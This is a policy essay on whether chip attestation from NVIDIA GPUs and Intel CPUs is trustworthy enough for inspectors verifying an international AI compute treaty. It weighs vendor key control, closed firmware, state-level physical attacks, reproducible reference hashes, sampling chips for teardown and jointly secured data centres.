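Even if NVIDIA destroys its copies of each GPU's private key, as it says it does, it could still certify a new key generated on an ordinary computer. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify a key can, in principle, produce valid reports for any measurement without the chip. She considers this the hardest part of the hardware to accept.

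Intel has similar power over the CPU's report. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100s and Intel CPUs on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's signing key. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered report without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS calls this unlikely, which may satisfy a company choosing a cloud provider but would hardly satisfy a Chinese inspector in an American data center, since the US government might press NVIDIA and Intel, both American companies, to help falsify reports. An American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei's AI chips.

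Inspectors could stop a vendor from inventing GPUs after an on-site count by recording every GPU's public key during the count and rejecting any new key until they visit again. This would not reveal whether someone had copied a GPU's private key before the count.

The closed firmware is harder to deal with. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's signature on the firmware does not show that it is free of vulnerabilities. They could not find out how the GPU security processor that decrypts incoming data and erases memory receives its firmware or updates.

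Inspectors also depend on NVIDIA's online services. If NVIDIA closed them, by choice or by government order, inspectors could still check signatures and compare measurements with saved reference files, but they would not learn about new revocations or have reference values for new firmware. The parties could agree that NVIDIA must deposit each new reference file with both sides.

### Checking without the vendor's verdict

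Inspectors can at least avoid relying on a vendor's overall verdict. CENSUS tried two ways of checking an Intel report. In one, it sent the report to Intel's appraisal service, which returned a signed result. In the other, it downloaded the certificates, revocation lists and version information from Intel and did the checking itself. This took more work but removed the need to trust the appraisal service.

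Being able to check the report directly is a real advantage, because CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during its tests. It warns that customers who accept the service's answer without comparing it to the original report are trusting the service instead of the hardware. But a direct check still depends on Intel's keys, since a report that Intel had forged with the expected measurements would pass.

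Third parties can repeat the check if they have the raw report, the certificates and the reference files. Two governments and a neutral body could each run it, and matching results would show that none of them had misreported the outcome. A third party that did not choose the nonce would have to trust the inspector that it was fresh, unless the parties had generated it together. All of them would still rely on the same NVIDIA root certificate.

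### A cloud customer's enemy and an inspector's

NVIDIA's protections are already meant to keep out a strong attacker, the cloud operator. According to Gu and colleagues, the operator may control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, rewrite the GPU's flash memory, move the GPU to another virtual machine, and record the traffic between CPU and GPU.

The threat model excludes opening the GPU's package and probing the connections to its memory, which it treats as highly impractical. It also excludes denial of service, because whoever runs a machine can always switch it off. The design reflects the first exclusion, since the GPU's own memory, unlike a confidential VM's, is unencrypted and protected only by the firewall.

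Under a treaty, the attacker may be a state that owns the building, has years to work on the chips, and runs its own semiconductor laboratories. A RAND report quoted by Ansari found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". According to Gloria Z, a state could realistically use published physical attacks to extract secret keys from machines it controls, and anyone with such a key can sign false reports that pass verification.

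The flaws that matter to a treaty inspector differ from those that matter to a customer, because the treaty's prover runs both the host and the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues found that the host can read the headers of commands passing between the driver and the GPU, and can sometimes infer the type of command. A customer would want NVIDIA to fix this, but an inspector would not care, because the prover already knows what it is running. The inspector needs to know whether the GPU can be made to sign something false, and the GPU's half of the system is closed to researchers.

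Denial of service is also more serious when the site is distrusted. A customer whose machine stops working can go to another provider, but a prover who can make attestation fail at will has an excuse for any gap in the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or making the refusal a separate offence. The parties would still have to distinguish a refusal from a genuine breakdown.

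A large number of chips gives the inspector some protection. A key taken from one GPU can only produce reports for that GPU, so forging reports for 500 registered GPUs would take 500 keys. Ansari argues that attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. He worries more about a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture, which would be in every chip of a production run.

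### Is the hardware good enough?

Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, verification features built into AI chips will have unfixable flaws that let a prover bypass them. They cite a poor track record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. When they wrote in 2025, NVIDIA had no bug bounty program, and its GPUs lacked a region dedicated entirely to security.

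Some flaws are in read-only code, which no update can change, so fixing them may require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features may be secure enough, and that security can improve. Breaking the startup protection of iPhones was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

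Ansari thinks cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and should leave evidence when a state does it. He considers tamper-proof chips the wrong standard and compares his approach with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of tampering and do not try to make it impossible. His argument is weaker for attacks that extract a secret by observing a chip from outside, some of which may leave no mark. A prover could also report a damaged chip as a routine failure and scrap it, so inspectors would need access to discarded chips.

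Gloria Z gives a different reason for optimism. Many proposed verification mechanisms need new chips, but cloud companies already sell confidential VMs, and firms such as Apple and Google use protected hardware in private AI services. She argues that customers who demand proof of privacy are paying for much of what inspectors need, and that a long list of vulnerabilities does not mean the approach is broken. But she considers today's hardware too vulnerable for a treaty. She also concedes that companies gain little from defending against a hostile state, so commercial funding may stop before the hardware is strong enough.

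None of the three thinks a treaty could rely on today's chips alone, and Ansari says that attestation strong enough to resist a state still requires research and development. They disagree about whether the remaining work is mostly to repair what exists or to replace it. The answer may differ between uses, since Baker and colleagues are most doubtful about complex mechanisms. A report that identifies a GPU requires far less of the chip than software that supervises every job on it. An inspector could reasonably use today's reports to help count chips but refuse to rely on a workload certificate from the same hardware.

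### Reference values that both sides make

If an inspector and a prover can each compute the expected hash, neither has to accept the vendor's value. CENSUS showed this for one important component, the Intel program that signs a confidential VM's reports. It compiled the program from Intel's published source code, using Intel's published build environment with fixed tool versions, and got the same hash as the version Intel had signed.

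The parties to a treaty could turn this into a routine.

1. The vendor gives both sides the source code and the exact build instructions.
2. Each side compiles the code on its own computers and hashes the result.
3. The two sides compare their hashes with each other and with the vendor's release.
4. Experts from both sides read the code, and both governments sign the hash.

A mismatch in step 3 could have an innocent cause. CENSUS noticed that one of Intel's build scripts reuses an old environment if it finds one, which can change the output.

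| Component | Could both sides make a reference value? |
|---|---|
| Operating system and application | Yes, if the developer shares the code and the build is reproducible; CENSUS predicted some of the startup measurements exactly |
| NVIDIA's kernel module | Probably, because the source code is public |
| Intel's report-signing program | Yes, CENSUS did so |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine | Not when CENSUS tested it in 2025 |
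| Google's firmware for the virtual machine | Google has a tool for checking the measurement but has not published the source code |
| NVIDIA's GPU firmware | No, because the code is closed |

NVIDIA would have to show its GPU firmware code to experts from both sides. Until then, the parties could publish every reference file in a shared log, so that NVIDIA could not quietly issue a special version for one site. Joint reference values would not help if the chip's hardware misreports its measurements.

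### Opening a sample of chips

Inspectors can check hardware by scanning chips and taking some of them apart. Baker and colleagues propose this mainly for small monitoring devices, together with supervision of their manufacture. To check an AI chip, which is far more complex, inspectors would need the design files and a reliable way to match them to a scan, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

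The number of chips inspectors need to take apart depends on the kind of tampering. If a prover has altered 100 of 10,000 GPUs, taking apart 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, that destroys $9 million worth of chips. If the prover has altered only ten, a 95% chance requires taking apart about 2,600 chips, worth $78 million. Inspectors could recognise such tampering by comparing the chips with an untouched one. A backdoor from the factory would be in every chip, so inspectors would need only a handful, but they would have no clean chip for comparison.

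Smaller and more open security parts would make this easier. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for a root of trust, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products. A GPU could contain such a part even if the rest of its design stayed secret. She also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a chip's identity from tiny random manufacturing differences, so the vendor would not have to generate the key. Ansari notes that the security of these circuits for this purpose needs more research.

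### A data center that both sides secure

The parties could also do the sensitive checking on a small number of machines that both have vetted. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes a mutually verified data center for computations that don't reveal either side's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could divide the work of securing one. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the room around them, blocks wireless signals and checks what people carry out, so its models and data stay inside. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". Cankaya's auditing room is a small version of the same idea.

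Such a facility could be much smaller than the clusters it checks. Re-running a random 0.1% of a month's work by 10,000 GPUs would take 7,200 GPU-hours, which ten GPUs could supply in a month. Vetting ten GPUs would be far easier than vetting 10,000, although large models would need more than ten just to fit in memory.

If the verifier distrusts the prover's brand of chip, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the prover's code to run on the verifier's own hardware, though rounding would again make the results differ. Simulating the prover's chip in software would avoid the conversion, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so it would suit only tiny tests.

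The shared data center can test only what the prover brings to it, so something at the main cluster still has to record what ran there. If that record relies on a GPU's signature, the original problem returns. Harack and colleagues therefore combine the shared facility with purpose-built verification hardware in ordinary data centers, separate from the AI chips. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
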